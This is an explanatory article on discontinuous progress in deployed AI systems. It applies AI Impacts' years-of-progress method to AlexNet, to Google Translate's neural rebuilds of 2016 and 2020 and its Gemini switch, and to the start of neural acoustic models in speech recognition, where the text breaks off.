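# Discontinuous progress in deployed AI systems: when one change brings gains equal to years of earlier work

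## What counts as a jump, and how it is measured in years

*The Great A.I. Awakening* (Lewis-Kraus, 2016), a magazine article on Google's switch to neural networks, reports that Google Translate improved overnight in 2016 by roughly as much as its old system had gained in its entire lifetime. This is a claim of discontinuous progress in a deployed AI system. A deployed system, unlike a research prototype, is used regularly by people outside the team that built it. Its progress is discontinuous when a single step takes it far above where the earlier trend would have put it. Such a step is called a discontinuity, or a jump, and its size is usually measured in years of progress, which is the gain divided by the yearly rate of improvement before it. For example, a gain of 10 points on a measure that had been rising by 2 points a year is five years of progress.

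Jumps matter mainly to people who forecast AI, because a standard way to forecast is extrapolation, which means extending a past trend, and extrapolation misses jumps. Most known cases involve an incumbent, which is the method a product uses now, and a challenger that may replace it.

### Neural networks in brief

A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, combines them and passes on the result. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight, and the weights store nearly everything the network can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an image network in which the early layers may pick out edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces.

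Training sets the network's weights. The network processes an example, and an algorithm compares the output with the right answer and adjusts the weights to reduce the error slightly. Millions of these adjustments replace rules that a programmer would otherwise write by hand. The result depends heavily on the amount of data and on compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run the model.

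The architecture is the network's design, meaning which computations it performs and how they connect. Engineers can enlarge a network or train it on more examples without changing its architecture. But they often change several of these at once, which makes it hard to tell later which change produced a gain.

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is an architecture for sequences such as sentences and recorded speech. It reads one item at a time and keeps a running memory. Adjustable gates control what enters the memory, what stays and what drops out. Information from the start of a long sentence has to survive many updates. The steps also have to run in order, so it is hard to spread the work over many processors.

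Attention is a mechanism that lets a network draw directly on the parts of the input that matter most at each step. A translation network about to produce a German verb can give most weight to the English verb, wherever it appears in the sentence, instead of relying on a memory of everything in between. Engineers can add attention to an LSTM.

A Transformer uses attention in successive layers to relate all the items of a sequence to one another at once, instead of reading them one by one. Since it can process the items simultaneously, training runs well on chips that do many calculations in parallel. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that most of the leading general-purpose models now have this architecture.

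### From a trend to a number of years

The most fully worked-out method for sizing a jump comes from AI Impacts, a research project on the likely course of AI, which developed it on older technologies such as ships, bridges and explosives. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains it with an example. Suppose that the last measurement, five years ago, was 600 units, and that progress had been running at 2 units a year. A new development now reaches 800. The gain is 200 units, or 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have passed in the meantime, and the old trend would have covered those anyway, so the discontinuity is 95 years. In general:

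discontinuity = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly rate − years elapsed

Because of the subtraction at the end, AI Impacts counts no discontinuity when a technology stands still for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once, since the new point lies on the old trend line. A product that its owners neglect for years and then bring up to date could therefore score zero even if the update astonishes its users.

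AI Impacts calculates the past rate as the average progress between the first and last points of a chosen period, rather than by fitting a line through all the points. It requires at least two earlier points. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) calls a discontinuity moderate if it equals between 10 and 100 years of progress at the past rate, and large if it equals 100 years or more.

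Many steps clear those thresholds because the earlier data were too sparse or uneven for any trend line through them to deserve much trust. AI Impacts therefore calls a discontinuity "robust" only if the earlier trend was well enough established that the new point clearly falls outside any plausible continuation of it. Grace (2020) says in *Discontinuous progress in history* that this label reflects personal judgment, and describes only ten events as both "large" and "robust".

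### Choices that change the answer

Choosing what to put into the calculation, starting with the metric, is much harder than the arithmetic. For a cotton gin, a machine that takes the seeds out of cotton, AI Impacts lists output per minute in a laboratory, output per worker per day in real use, cost, and number of injuries. A new machine can greatly improve one of these and barely change another. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, of 1858, is an extreme case. AI Impacts counts it as a discontinuity of 2,085 years for short messages. But the cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, and Grace points out that a text of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

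Whether AI progress shows a jump can also depend on which score is used. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts on their taste in research experiments, tested two scores for the same models for a break in trend. The test tries a series of model release dates as possible breaks, fits separate lines before and after each, and checks whether the best split beats a single line by more than chance would produce. One score, the compute multiplier, showed a clear break in December 2025. The best split for the other, the performance multiplier, fell on the same date, but chance alone would produce a split that good about 12% of the time, so *TasteVal* keeps a single trend for that score.

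The size of a discontinuity in years also depends on the shape of the curve used for the earlier trend. The 600-to-800 example assumes a straight line. If the trend had instead grown by a third of one percent a year, which is also 2 units a year at a level of 600, it would have reached 800 in about 86 years, and the discontinuity would be 81 years instead of 95. The difference is small here because growth was slow, but it can be enormous. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and Grace puts it around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But the Royal Navy records used for the earlier trend look more like a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a definite date. Measured against that curve, the ship is only 11 or 13 years early.

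AI Impacts handles this with rules of thumb. It treats a trend as linear unless it curves upward, and leans towards exponential when in doubt. For AI, the choice is still disputed. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks the length of the tasks they can complete and fits an exponential curve to the results. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits S-shaped curves to the same data, with one component for a model's basic ability and one for reasoning, and predicts a plateau in the near future. METR's figures of November 2026 were still rising fast, so the predicted plateau looks wrong. The two models differed mostly beyond the period covered by the data, so the data could not show which was right.

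Whether a gain counts as a jump also depends on the period used to calculate the past rate. Land speed records show no discontinuity of more than ten years if one straight line is fitted to all of them, but AI Impacts finds four, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years, when the records are split into several straight stretches. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which asks how AI companies could tell that a model has sped up AI progress, argues for a baseline with fixed dates. If the baseline keeps moving forward, a steady acceleration also keeps raising the past rate, and a jump may never show up however large the total gain. A slow baseline exaggerates jumps, because the gain is divided by the past rate. If a product had almost stopped improving, nearly any gain comes out as decades of progress.

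For deployed systems, a further choice, possibly the biggest, is whether to use the trend of the product or that of the research frontier, meaning the best published result on the task at each date, whether or not any product uses it. A competing method may improve in the laboratory for years while it is still too slow or too expensive to ship. When the product switches to it, users get all those years of improvement at once, so the product can jump suddenly even if the frontier improved gradually.

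Grace describes this pattern in the record for crossing the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships, but its range was far too short. Aeroplanes kept getting faster without affecting the Atlantic record until 1919, when the first non-stop flight beat the fastest liners by a factor of about four. For the speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic, AI Impacts counts that flight as a discontinuity of 351 years, though anyone following the development of aeroplanes could have predicted it.

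### AlexNet as a test case

AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the ImageNet image-recognition competition in 2012, illustrates these choices. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. A program could give five labels for each test image, and it made an error if none was correct. The table shows the lowest error rate in each year. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports the figures to 2014, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports the one for 2015.

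| Year | Winning entry | Error | Share of the previous year's error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 47% |

The winning error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011. AlexNet cut it by another 9.4 points the next year, which is nearly four years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* therefore puts the discontinuity at 3 years. It considers the raw error rate a weak measure, since going from 50% wrong to 49% is surely easier than halving an error of 2%. The discontinuity is 4 years when measured on the logarithm of the error and 6 years on its reciprocal. All three figures are below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, so it concludes that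 AlexNet was not a jump by its standard.

That conclusion rests on only two competitions before AlexNet, the minimum the method needs, so the "past trend" is a single interval. The organisers also replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories during that interval. Comparing results on a fixed set of images helps somewhat, because the categories stay the same. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that AlexNet had a 17.0% error rate on the 2010 test images, compared with 28.2% for the best entry in that year's competition and 25.7% for the best method published between then and AlexNet. These figures imply a jump of about the same size.

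Measuring the past rate from the 2010 winner to the 2012 runner-up gives a different result. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the runner-up's error was 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner's, so the older methods had apparently stalled. The past rate is then 1 point a year, and AlexNet's 9.8-point lead equals almost ten years of progress, or nearly thirteen on the logarithmic scale. Since one additional data point puts AlexNet over the threshold, the finding of "no jump above ten years" is weak evidence that there wasn't one.

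This research reached a product the following year, when Google built similar networks into the search function for users' own photos. Rosenberg (2013) reports in *Improving Photo Search* that, on Google's test set, the networks had double the average precision (a score for how well a search ranks the right pictures) of the other approaches the company had tried, and that they went from an academic laboratory to launch in a little over six months. This gain can't be converted into years of progress, because the comparison is between methods on one test set and there is no yearly rate of improvement to divide it by.

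### Large, sudden, and from one change

People who call something a breakthrough tend to conflate three claims: that the gain was large, that it was sudden, and that one change caused it. Any of these can be true without the others, and each requires different evidence.

Measuring the size of a jump requires only the results before and after it. For example, AlexNet removed more than a third of the remaining errors in a year, and that figure doesn't depend on the earlier trend.

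Judging whether a gain was sudden takes a series of measurements, preferably from both before and after it. The 2014 and 2015 winners of the ImageNet competition each removed a larger share of the remaining error than AlexNet had in 2012, so by that measure AlexNet looks like the start of a faster trend rather than a lone leap. Grace sees something similar in superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough. One new compound in 1987 raised the record temperature by 140 years' worth of progress, and it belonged to a family of materials that kept raising the record by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before. A lone leap and the start of a faster trend are hard to tell apart when they happen. In simulations for *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a statistical method detected a doubling of the pace of AI progress about three months after it began,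 and detection took about four times as long when there was eight times as much noise.

Testing the claim of a single cause requires experiments that change one thing at a time, and Krizhevsky and colleagues ran several. Spreading a larger network over two graphics processors cut the error by 1.2 points compared with a smaller network on one. Rescaling the activity of neighbouring units also cut it by 1.2 points, and changing how the network condenses its intermediate results cut it by 0.3. A simpler type of unit let a small test network reach a given training error six times faster, and the team could not have experimented with networks of this size without it. Even with these changes, a single network had an error of 18.2%. Averaging the predictions of five networks gave the winning 16.4%, and adding two more that had trained on a larger collection of images gave the often-quoted 15.3%.

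None of the core design was new. Convolutional networks went back to the 1980s, and Rosenberg attributes their sudden success to both faster computers and better training techniques. "One change" fairly describes what happened to Google's photo search, where engineers adopted a new method in place of the others they had tried, but that method was better for several reasons. Krizhevsky and colleagues also gained 1.3 points by averaging each network's predictions over ten overlapping or mirrored crops of the same image. Including that, the gains they measured separately on this error rate total 5.8 points, more than half of AlexNet's 9.4-point improvement on the 2011 winner, though effects measured one at a time need not add up. The rest came from a deep network, a million labelled photographs, and two consumer graphics cards that could train the network on those photographs in under a week.

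## Google Translate: the neural rebuild of 2016 and the second rebuild of 2020

Unlike Google's photo search, Google Translate had a past rate of improvement to compare its jump with, because its engineers had been scoring it since shortly after its launch in 2006. When they replaced its core method ten years later, they could compare the gain with everything the old method had achieved.

Google had offered translation since 2001, at first with commercial software. According to Google's *Breaking down the language barrier* (2012), the translation quality wasn't very good and hardly improved in the first few years. Engineers then built a statistical system that learned from examples, and it went live in early 2006, starting with Chinese and Arabic. By 2016 Translate had more than 500 million monthly users, Lewis-Kraus reports, but its gains in quality had slowed considerably over the previous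 four years.

### Translating by phrases

The 2006 system was phrase-based, meaning it translated a sentence in pieces. Building such a system requires a large collection of texts with human translations. A program uses these to estimate how often each short run of words in one language corresponds to a given run in the other, and stores the results in a table. To translate a new sentence, the system cuts it into fragments, looks up likely translations of each, and arranges them in a plausible order.

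Other components help choose among the many possible results. *Is Neural Machine Translation Ready for Deployment?* (Junczys-Dowmunt, Dwojak and Hoang, 2016) describes a system much like the one then in use at the United Nations. One of its components estimates how phrases change order between the two languages. Another, a language model, scores how natural each run of up to five words looks in the target language. Words further apart than that have little influence on each other, which is a serious problem in German, for example, where the verb can come at the end of a long clause.

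Jun Rekimoto, a computer scientist at the University of Tokyo, noticed Google Translate's change of method in November 2016. He had translated the opening of Hemingway's "The Snows of Kilimanjaro" into Japanese, and he used Translate to turn it back into English. The passage ends with a leopard that had died near the summit. A day earlier, Translate's output would have included "Whether the leopard had what the demand at that altitude". The new version was "No one has ever explained what leopard wanted at that altitude."

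### How GNMT translates a sentence

Google called the new system Google Neural Machine Translation (GNMT). It consists of two LSTM networks, an encoder and a decoder, with attention between them. The encoder converts the source sentence into vectors (lists of numbers), which the decoder uses to write the translation. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) describe the steps in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*.

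The system first splits the text into wordpieces, which are common words and fragments of rarer ones. In the phrase "Jet makers feud", for example, "makers" stays whole, but "Jet" becomes "J" and "et", and "feud" becomes "fe" and "ud". A vocabulary of about 32,000 wordpieces covers practically any text, so the system can handle words missing from its training data. Both languages share one vocabulary, so a name splits the same way in both, which makes it easier for the network to learn to copy it.

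The encoder has eight LSTM layers of 1,024 units each. The bottom layer reads the sentence in both directions, because a word that affects the translation may come later. The other seven read in one direction, so each can start work on its own processor before the layer below has finished. The encoder outputs one vector for each wordpiece.

Stacks of LSTM layers this deep are normally very hard to train. Wu and colleagues found that plain stacks worked well up to four layers, barely with six, and very poorly beyond eight. They solved this with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output:

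input to the next layer = this layer's output + this layer's input

Each layer then only has to learn a correction to what it receives. The signal that adjusts the weights during training can also pass back through the additions without fading.

For each wordpiece of the translation, a small attention network gives every position in the source sentence a score. The system turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

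weight of a position = exp(its score) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all positions

It then averages the encoder's vectors using these weights and passes the result to the decoder. The decoder, which also has eight layers, assigns a probability to every wordpiece in the vocabulary, given the source sentence and the translation so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen wordpieces gives the probability of the whole translation.

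Always taking the likeliest next wordpiece can lead to a poor sentence. GNMT instead keeps several partial translations at once, extends each of them, and drops the weakest. Raw probability would be a bad way to rank them, because every additional wordpiece multiplies the total by a number below 1, and short translations would win. There is also nothing in it to stop the decoder from skipping part of the source. Wu and colleagues therefore used this score:

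score = log(probability) ÷ ((5 + length) ÷ 6)^0.2 + 0.2 × sum of log(min(attention received, 1))

The divisor is the length normalization, which partly offsets the lower probability of long sentences. It is about 1.33 for a translation of 20 wordpieces. The last term is the coverage penalty, a sum over the source wordpieces. A source wordpiece that received a total attention of 0.1 over the whole translation lowers the score by about 0.46, while one that received 1 or more does not lower it.

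On an English-French test, these two refinements raised the network's BLEU from 30.3 to 31.4. BLEU, the standard automatic score for machine translation, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with human reference translations.

Finally, the system used low-precision arithmetic. Wu and colleagues stored the weights as 8-bit integers, which can take only 256 values, and kept the network's running totals within fixed limits during training so that rounding would do little harm. Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) are chips built for fast multiplication at this precision. One machine took 1,322 seconds to translate 6,003 sentences on its ordinary processors and 384 seconds when it also used a single TPU. The two BLEU scores were within 0.01 of each other.

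### The internal tests and the years they imply

Google's researchers first compared a neural system with the production system in about March 2016. Mike Schuster, who led the neural work, chose English to French. Macduff Hughes, the director of Google Translate, had advised against it because the production system was already so good at that pair that an improvement wouldn't be obvious. The neural system scored 7 BLEU points higher. At the time, Lewis-Kraus explains, people in the field considered a gain of one point very good and a gain of two outstanding. Hughes told Schuster's team that the production system had gained less than half as much in the previous four years.

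Human raters then scored both systems' translations on a scale from 0 to 6. The neural system averaged 0.4 points higher, a gain roughly equal to the old system's total improvement over its lifetime.

The 7-point gain equals at least 8 years of earlier progress, because the old system had improved by less than half that much in four years, or less than 0.875 points a year. The ratings give about 10 years, based on a gain of 0.4 over the ten years from 2006, or 0.04 a year. Google tested both systems at the same time, so no elapsed time has to be subtracted. By AI Impacts' standard, the switch is therefore around the ten-year threshold for a moderate discontinuity.

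These figures are much less certain than they look. The ten-year figure is the product's age, because any gain equal to all of a product's earlier progress converts to its whole lifetime. Google's engineers had started work on better translation in 2003, so counting from then would give up to 13 years. The eight-year figure is a minimum that depends on one remark about a slow period. If the old system had gained 2 points in those four years instead of almost 3.5, the figure would be 14 years.

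BLEU points are also probably not a steady unit of quality. In the internal test, a gain of 7 BLEU points came with a gain of 0.4 in the ratings. On a public English-French test, Wu and colleagues found a gain of only 3.35 points over a phrase-based system, but raters put the difference at 0.59. When they trained the network further to increase its BLEU score, the score rose by another 0.8 points but the ratings didn't improve. Salim Roukos, one of BLEU's inventors, told Communications of the ACM (*Deep Learning Takes on Translation*) that the score isn't very good for single sentences, and that he and his colleagues had expected to have something better within three to five years.

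The human ratings have held up better. Wu and colleagues repeated them on a later version of GNMT, for translation in both directions between English and French, Spanish and Chinese. The gains ranged from 0.30 for French to English to 0.57 for Chinese to English, and averaged 0.44. At the old system's rate of 0.04 a year, those gains equal between 7 and 14 years of progress. But this estimate applies one rate to all six directions, and the old system had surely improved faster in some than in others.

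Google's best-known claim, that GNMT reduced translation errors by 60%, comes from the same ratings. Nobody counted errors. The percentage is the share of the gap between the old system and human translators that GNMT closed:

reduction = (GNMT's rating − old rating) ÷ (human rating − old rating)

From English to Spanish, for example, the old system scored 4.885, GNMT 5.428 and human translators 5.504, so GNMT closed 87% of the gap. The lowest figure for the six translation directions was 58%. For each direction, raters saw 500 isolated sentences from Wikipedia and news sites, and Wu and colleagues call these sentences relatively simplistic. Users often type odd fragments instead of full sentences, and documents have context that isolated sentences lack. Schuster complained to Lewis-Kraus about a headline that called the translations indistinguishable from human ones. He had wanted readers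 to know that the system was much better than before but not as good as people.

### The product's jump beside the research frontier

Progress in neural translation looks different on the public tests that researchers outside Google could follow. The table shows results on a widely used English-French test. Teams often combine several networks to get a higher score, so the last column gives those results separately. Some of the earlier systems also used a separate program to help replace rare words.

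| System | Single model, BLEU | Several models combined, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based system | 37.0 | – |
| Six-layer LSTM with rare-word step, 2015 | 33.1 | 37.5 |
| Baidu's Deep-Att, June 2016 | 37.7 | – |
| Deep-Att with rare-word step | 39.2 | 40.4 |
| GNMT, September 2016 | 38.95 | 40.35 |
| GNMT with further training on its score | 39.92 | 41.16 |

In 2015 a neural system that combined several networks beat the phrase-based one by half a point. The Chinese search company Baidu made the largest improvement after that. GNMT beat the best earlier single model that worked without outside help by only 1.2 points, and its basic version scored slightly below Baidu's model with the rare-word step. When Baidu's paper appeared, Google's team saw that the architecture was similar to its own and that the results were close to those of its own tests in February and March.

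On this evidence, most of the advance had happened in research before it reached the product. The phrase-based Translate stayed in service while neural systems caught up with it and then overtook it. Kyunghyun Cho, who worked on neural translation at the University of Montreal, dates this shift to a 2015 research workshop, which he recalls in Communications of the ACM as the first time that Google's translations were no better than those of the academic systems.

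The 7-point and 1.2-point gains can be compared only loosely, because they come from different test sets with different reference translations. The first gain is over a phrase-based product, and the second is over a rival neural network. On the public test, a single GNMT model beat a phrase-based system by only 2 points. Google made a larger advance over previous research on English to German, where GNMT scored 24.6, about 4 points above the best earlier single models that Wu and colleagues list.

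The public tests also show that much of GNMT's gain over the phrase-based system came from details of its design, not just from the switch to a neural network. From English to French, GNMT scored 37.9 with whole words, about 1 point less than with wordpieces. Length normalization and the coverage penalty added another 1.1 points on a related test set. Without any of these, the score might have been around 36.8, no better than the phrase-based system's, though the separate effects may not add up exactly.

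### Why the size of the gain varied so much

In independent tests, switching from phrase-based to neural translation produced anything from a large loss to a gain of 9 BLEU points. *Neural versus Phrase-Based Machine Translation Quality* (Bentivogli, Bisazza and colleagues, 2016), one of the most careful of these studies, examined four systems from a 2015 competition in translating TED talks from English to German. Five professional translators corrected the output for 600 sentences with as few changes as possible, and the number of changes served as a measure of quality.

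The neural system scored 31.1 BLEU, compared with 25.8 for the best phrase-based one, and needed 26% less correction than its closest competitor. It made half as many word-order errors and 70% fewer errors in placing verbs, where a method that works on short phrases should be weak. The neural method's advantage in this test didn't come from having more data, since its developers had used no German text other than the translations, while its rivals had up to 3.1 billion words of additional text.

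Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues compared neural and phrase-based translation in 30 directions between the six official languages of the United Nations, using about 11 million sentences from its documents. The neural systems were as good or better in every direction except French to Spanish. They gained 7 to 9 points in directions involving Chinese, but much less in many others. A more elaborate phrase-based system, which can handle phrases with gaps, achieved less than half of that gain between Chinese and English. It beat the neural system from French and Russian into English until the researchers trained the neural system for another eight days.

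The amount of data turned out to be crucial. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, trained both kinds of system to translate from English to Spanish, and repeated this with larger and larger shares of the same texts:

| Words of English training text | Neural, BLEU | Phrase-based, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 1.6 | 16.4 |
| 24.1 million | 25.7 | 24.7 |
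| 385.7 million | 31.1 | 28.4 |

The neural system overtook the phrase-based system at about 15 million words of training data. With the least data, the neural system produced fluent Spanish unrelated to the source. With the most data, adding a language model trained on 2 billion words raised the phrase-based system's score to 30.4 and reduced the neural system's lead to 0.7 points.

Google's production collections were 100 to 1,000 times as large as the public ones, and Koehn and Knowles' results suggest that such quantities favour the neural method. This may be why GNMT gained 7 points in Google's internal tests but only 2 over the phrase-based system on the public test, although the tests differ in too many ways to be sure. Someone who had watched only the public scores would have underestimated what the switch could do for Translate, though they might have expected too much for languages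 with little translated text.

Neural systems were also worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. When Koehn and Knowles trained German-English systems on medical documents and tested them on legal ones, the neural system scored 3.9 and the phrase-based one 10.2. A neural system trained on software manuals translated the German for "Look around you" as "Switches to paused". The phrase-based system left some of the German words untranslated, so a reader could at least see that something had gone wrong. The phrase-based system was also better on sentences longer than about 60 wordpieces. The effect of length was milder in the TED talks, where the neural system's quality fell faster in sentences of more than 35 words but stayed ahead at every length.

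### What it took to make the switch

The basic ideas were much older than the product. Researchers had proposed LSTMs in the 1990s and had been representing words as lists of numbers for more than ten years. In September 2014 three papers appeared within about a week that, in Lewis-Kraus's account, supplied the remaining theory. Quoc Le of Google Brain, the company's neural-network research group, wrote one of them with colleagues. But Le's model didn't work very well on sentences longer than about seven words, and he had trained it on public data. Schuster spent the next two years turning the idea into something Google could use. Two more engineers joined him in autumn 2015, and they took two months to reproduce Le's results on Google's new software.

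In February 2016 two leaders of Google Brain, Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado, proposed to Hughes over lunch that they rebuild Translate. Hughes knew that people at Google and elsewhere had been trying for years to make neural translation work at production scale, with little success. He said they could maybe do it in three years, and Dean said they could do it by the end of the year.

Dean was right. In September 2016, GNMT took over all of Translate's Chinese-to-English work, about 18 million translations a day (Le and Schuster, 2016, *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale*). By November, nine months after the lunch, it handled much of the traffic between English and eight languages. The rest of the hundred-odd languages were due to follow by the end of 2017. Geoffrey Hinton, who had worked on neural networks since the 1960s and was by then at Google, had also been too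 cautious. He told Lewis-Kraus that in 2014 he had expected the work that led to neural translation to take at least five more years.

Dean could do a lot to make his own forecast come true, because he ran the group that would do the work and had already arranged for the chips it would need, so the outcome doesn't prove that optimists forecast better. Hughes was judging from a long record of failed attempts. After the March results came in, Hughes himself stopped all projects on the old system, and without that decision his estimate of three years might have been about right.

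After the test, the team grew from three people to more than thirty by April. Hughes asked whether they should request a thousand more graphics processors for training, Schuster suggested 2,000, and they had them ten days later. At least 20 people were running week-long experiments at any given time. One model suddenly began dropping all the numbers from its translations for no apparent reason. The team added wordpieces, length normalization and the coverage penalty in late spring, and Schuster thought each improved the results by perhaps a few per cent.

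Speed was the hardest obstacle. In February the neural system took ten seconds to translate a ten-word sentence. To find out how much delay people would tolerate, the Translate team secretly slowed the service down for a small share of users. These users didn't notice when a translation took five times as long as usual, but they did at eight times. For languages with heavy traffic, the team could accept almost no slowdown. The TPU provided much of the solution. Google had begun to design it before it had a translation system to run on it. Dean had calculated that if everyone spoke to their Android phones for three minutes a day, Google would need to double or triple its computing capacity to run neural networks for speech. The chips didn't work properly at first, and the engineer Yonghui Wu spent two months with the hardware team to find out why.

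Google's engineers were certain that they couldn't launch without TPUs, but other organisations could manage with less. Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues wrote a translation program for smaller networks and ran it on a graphics card for gaming PCs. It translated 865 words a second, nearly twice as many as the phrase-based system did on 16 processor threads of a server. Neural translation in general therefore didn't require special chips, but Google's larger networks and enormous traffic did.

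Like the neural system, the phrase-based system was accurate enough for users before it was fast enough. According to Google, an early version needed 1,000 machines and 40 hours to translate 1,000 sentences, but a year later the system took less than a second per sentence and produced better translations.

At the launch party, Hughes called the project a "step function forward", comparing the product with its own past. Roukos compared translation with other fields. He told Communications of the ACM that neural networks had produced step changes in image analysis and speech recognition, but that the improvement in translation, although significant, "has not been as great" so far.

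### The second rebuild, 2019–2020

Google replaced GNMT after less than four years. Caswell and Liang (2020), in *Recent Advances in Google Translate*, report that a series of changes over the previous year had raised BLEU by an average of 5 points across more than 100 languages. They call this comparable to the gain from the 2016 switch to neural translation, and say that human comparisons of the old and new models confirmed it.

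The 2020 improvement came from several changes rather than a single replacement. Google replaced the encoder with a Transformer, an architecture its researchers had introduced in 2017, which makes better use of large amounts of compute than an LSTM does. It kept the older type of decoder, which works one item at a time, because that decoder was much faster and Google's tests suggested that most of the Transformer's advantage in quality came from the encoder.

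Several other changes concerned data. A new program for collecting translated texts from the web emphasized quality over quantity, because neural systems are more sensitive to bad examples than phrase-based ones. For 14 large language pairs, a better matching method also increased the number of sentences collected by an average of 29%. Engineers then used preliminary models to score every training example for noise, such as wrong or garbled translations. Training began with all the examples and gradually narrowed to smaller, cleaner sets.

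For languages with little translated text, Google added back-translation. One model translates sentences that people wrote in Yoruba, for example, into English. Google then uses the English translations and the Yoruba originals to train a new model to translate from English into Yoruba. The English may be clumsy, but the new model learns to produce Yoruba from sentences that people wrote. Google also trained one giant model to translate between English and all the other languages. Yiddish, for example, has few translated texts but benefits from what the model learns from related languages such as German and Dutch.

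The gains were largest where neural translation had been weakest. The 50 languages with the least data improved by 7 points on average. Since the average across all 108 supported languages was 5 points, the other 58 must have gained a little over 3 points on average. The second rebuild therefore probably improved French and Spanish much less than the first did, though it may have mattered more for languages like Yoruba and Malayalam.

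The number of years of progress that 5 points represent depends on the baseline. At the old system's rate of less than 0.875 points a year, they equal almost six years or more. A baseline that runs to 2019, however, also includes the 2016 jump. If Translate gained about 3.5 points from 2012 to 2016, another 7 from the switch, and nothing more until the second rebuild, it gained 10.5 points in seven years, or 1.5 a year. At that rate, 5 points equal only about three years. The calculation mixes English-French results with an average over all languages, so the exact numbers mean little, but it shows why a second jump of similar size equals fewer years of progress than the first.

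The second jump was also less sudden, because Google introduced the techniques over about a year. Caswell and Liang don't say how much each one contributed. Anyone who compared Translate in early 2019 with Translate in mid-2020 would have seen a leap, but someone who used it every week may have noticed only steady improvement.

### Gemini and the third change of method

Google has since begun to replace these specialised networks with Gemini, its family of large language models, which learn from text of all kinds and can do more than translate. Yao (2025) announced the change for written text in December 2025, in *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate*. The Decoder's *Google's new live translation beta uses Gemini to preserve tone and rhythm* reports that it began in the United States and India, for translation between English and nearly 20 languages.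 The main improvement was in idioms, slang and local expressions, which earlier systems had often translated word for word.

In September 2026, 石井 found that the Android app in Japan still let users choose the older "Classic" model instead of the "Advanced" one based on Gemini (*日本！Gemini統合「Google 翻訳」展開拡大【Android】*, 2026). In 2016, users in Tokyo got the new system overnight and had no choice. When a new model is rolled out by country, language and device, the product does not jump in quality on a single date, even if the two models differ greatly.

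For live speech, the latest change may not be an improvement on every measure. Google began to introduce Gemini 4 Live Translate on December 2, 2026. In the company's own test, the first translated words came after 1.83 seconds, down from 3.20 with the previous model. But GeekRadar's *Google Translate starts speaking sooner* (2026) points out that later in the same recordings, the new model took longer on average to deliver the translation of a word after the speaker said it.

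## Speech recognition: neural acoustic models, 2009–2012

Speech recognition moved to neural networks about four years before Google Translate did. Google wrote a whole new system for Translate, but the speech groups at Microsoft, Google and IBM replaced only one component of their recognizers, the acoustic model. That is about as close to a single change as a working product is likely to get. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) collected the results of these three groups and the University of Toronto.

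### The old recognizer

A recognizer first cuts a recording into overlapping slices called frames, which typically last 25 milliseconds and start 10 milliseconds apart. It describes each frame with a short list of numbers based on the frequencies in the sound. Then it has to work out which words could have produced this sequence of frames.

Words consist of phones, the basic sounds of a language. A phone sounds different depending on its neighbours, so recognizers had a separate model for each phone in each context and divided each model into three successive states. Many of these states were similar enough to share parameters, but thousands of distinct states remained.

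A hidden Markov model treats speech as a sequence of states. At each frame the speaker either stays in the current state or moves on to the next, each with a certain probability, so a drawn-out vowel stays in the same states for more frames. The states are called "hidden" because the program must infer them from the sound.

The acoustic model linked the sound to the states. For decades this was a Gaussian mixture model, which described the typical sound of each state as a weighted sum of bell curves. For each new frame, it estimated how likely each state was to produce that sound. A search program combined these estimates with the scores of a language model, like the one in phrase-based translation, to find the best sentence.

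Hinton and colleagues illustrate the weakness of Gaussian mixtures with points close to the surface of a sphere. A suitable model can describe these points with a few parameters, but a mixture needs a huge number of Gaussians. The researchers argue that speech is similar, because a fairly small number of changing quantities produce it. The usual mixtures also gained little from using several frames together, because neighbouring frames are strongly correlated.

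### Replacing one component

The new acoustic model was a neural network with several hidden layers, which are the layers between input and output. It typically took in 11 consecutive frames and gave a probability for every state. This is the reverse of what a hidden Markov model needs, which is the probability of the sound given the state. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

p(sound | state) = p(state | sound) × p(sound) ÷ p(state)

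The frequency of each state in the training data gives p(state). The value of p(sound) isn't needed, because it is the same for every state and so doesn't affect the choice between them. The rest of the recognizer could therefore run as before.

Training the neural network depended on the older Gaussian system. The network had to learn the correct state for every frame, but human transcripts don't include these states. Engineers used a Gaussian system to align each recording with its transcript, then trained the network on the states from that alignment.

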